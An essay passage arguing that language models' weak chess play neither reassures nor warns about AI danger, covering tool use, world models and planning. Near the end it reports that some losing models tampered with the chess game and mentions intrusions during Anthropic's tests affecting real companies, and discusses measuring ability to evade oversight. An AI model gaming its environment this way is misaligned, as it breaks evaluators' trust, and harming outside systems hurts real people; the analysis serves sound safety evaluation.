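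There is good evidence that leading models can build such tools themselves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up that let it run programs. Astra wrote code to read the board, model the state of the game, search for solutions and make plans. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize points out that these results reflect the model and its tools together, so they aren't comparable with the human tests. Testing the two together is still the right way to judge what an agent can do in the world.

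Tools do not help every model equally. In July, Epoch AI let models run code while playing Earthborne Rangers in a few informal experiments and saw no significant improvement. An outside audit found that the models often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

Some planning problems have no equivalent of a chess engine. A program can list every legal chess move because the rules are complete and known, but nobody can write such a list for a negotiation or for persuading a suspicious colleague. Models could still lose track of the state in those settings, and their errors would be harder to notice than an illegal knight move. The reply that models can use tools therefore refutes the claim that bad chess shows a general inability to plan, but it doesn't show that models plan well where tools are scarce.

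### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for reassurance began with the claim that language models make illegal moves and lose at simple games. That was true of nearly every general chat model in 2023, but now it is true only for some models, games and prompts.

The next claim, that these failures come from having no world model and no look-ahead, doesn't hold as a general explanation. Models also misread boards and misapply rules, and some game-playing networks do represent the board or look ahead. The explanation might still be correct for a particular chatbot, because researchers haven't run the same internal tests on the leading models.

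A sceptic could defend the second claim by requiring a world model to be right in every legal position, a standard that none of the networks Balogh and Jelasity tested would meet. But this standard makes the third claim, that a system without such a model cannot plan outside games, much harder to defend. Astra almost certainly has no world model of chess by that standard either, yet it plans well in unfamiliar games when it can keep its earlier work.

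The third claim is wrong as a statement about what models *cannot* do. But a model's poor performance at a long, unfamiliar task is still evidence that the same model, with the same tools, will have trouble with similar tasks. Results from Earthborne Rangers supported such a prediction in July 2026, but that prediction was out of date by October.

The fourth claim is that an AI system could be dangerous only if it could plan over long periods against opposition. This holds at most for systems that pursue their own aims. The intrusions during Anthropic's tests affected real companies, even though Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises.

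Without the third and fourth claims, it does not follow that language models cannot be dangerous, even if everything the critics say about chess is true.

### Strong chess is not a warning either

A program can play a game very well without being able to plan anything else, so improvement at chess is not a sign of danger either. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, but it could plan only chess games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go, was just as narrow. Each program's high rating was evidence that it could search and evaluate positions in its own game, but not of what it might do in a company's computer network.

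Chess results could be slightly more informative about a general model, because the same network also writes code and operates software. But a developer can raise the model's chess rating by training it on more game records, or by connecting it to a chess network as Bhaskar and colleagues did with QUEEN. Neither change would make it better at evading oversight. A tester could estimate that ability better by measuring it directly, giving the model the tools and time it would have in use.

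How a model behaves during a game can matter more than whether it wins. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some models that were losing at chess tampered with the game instead of playing on. A tester who recorded only the results would have counted those games as more evidence that language models are bad at chess, and missed the tampering, which is relevant to safety.
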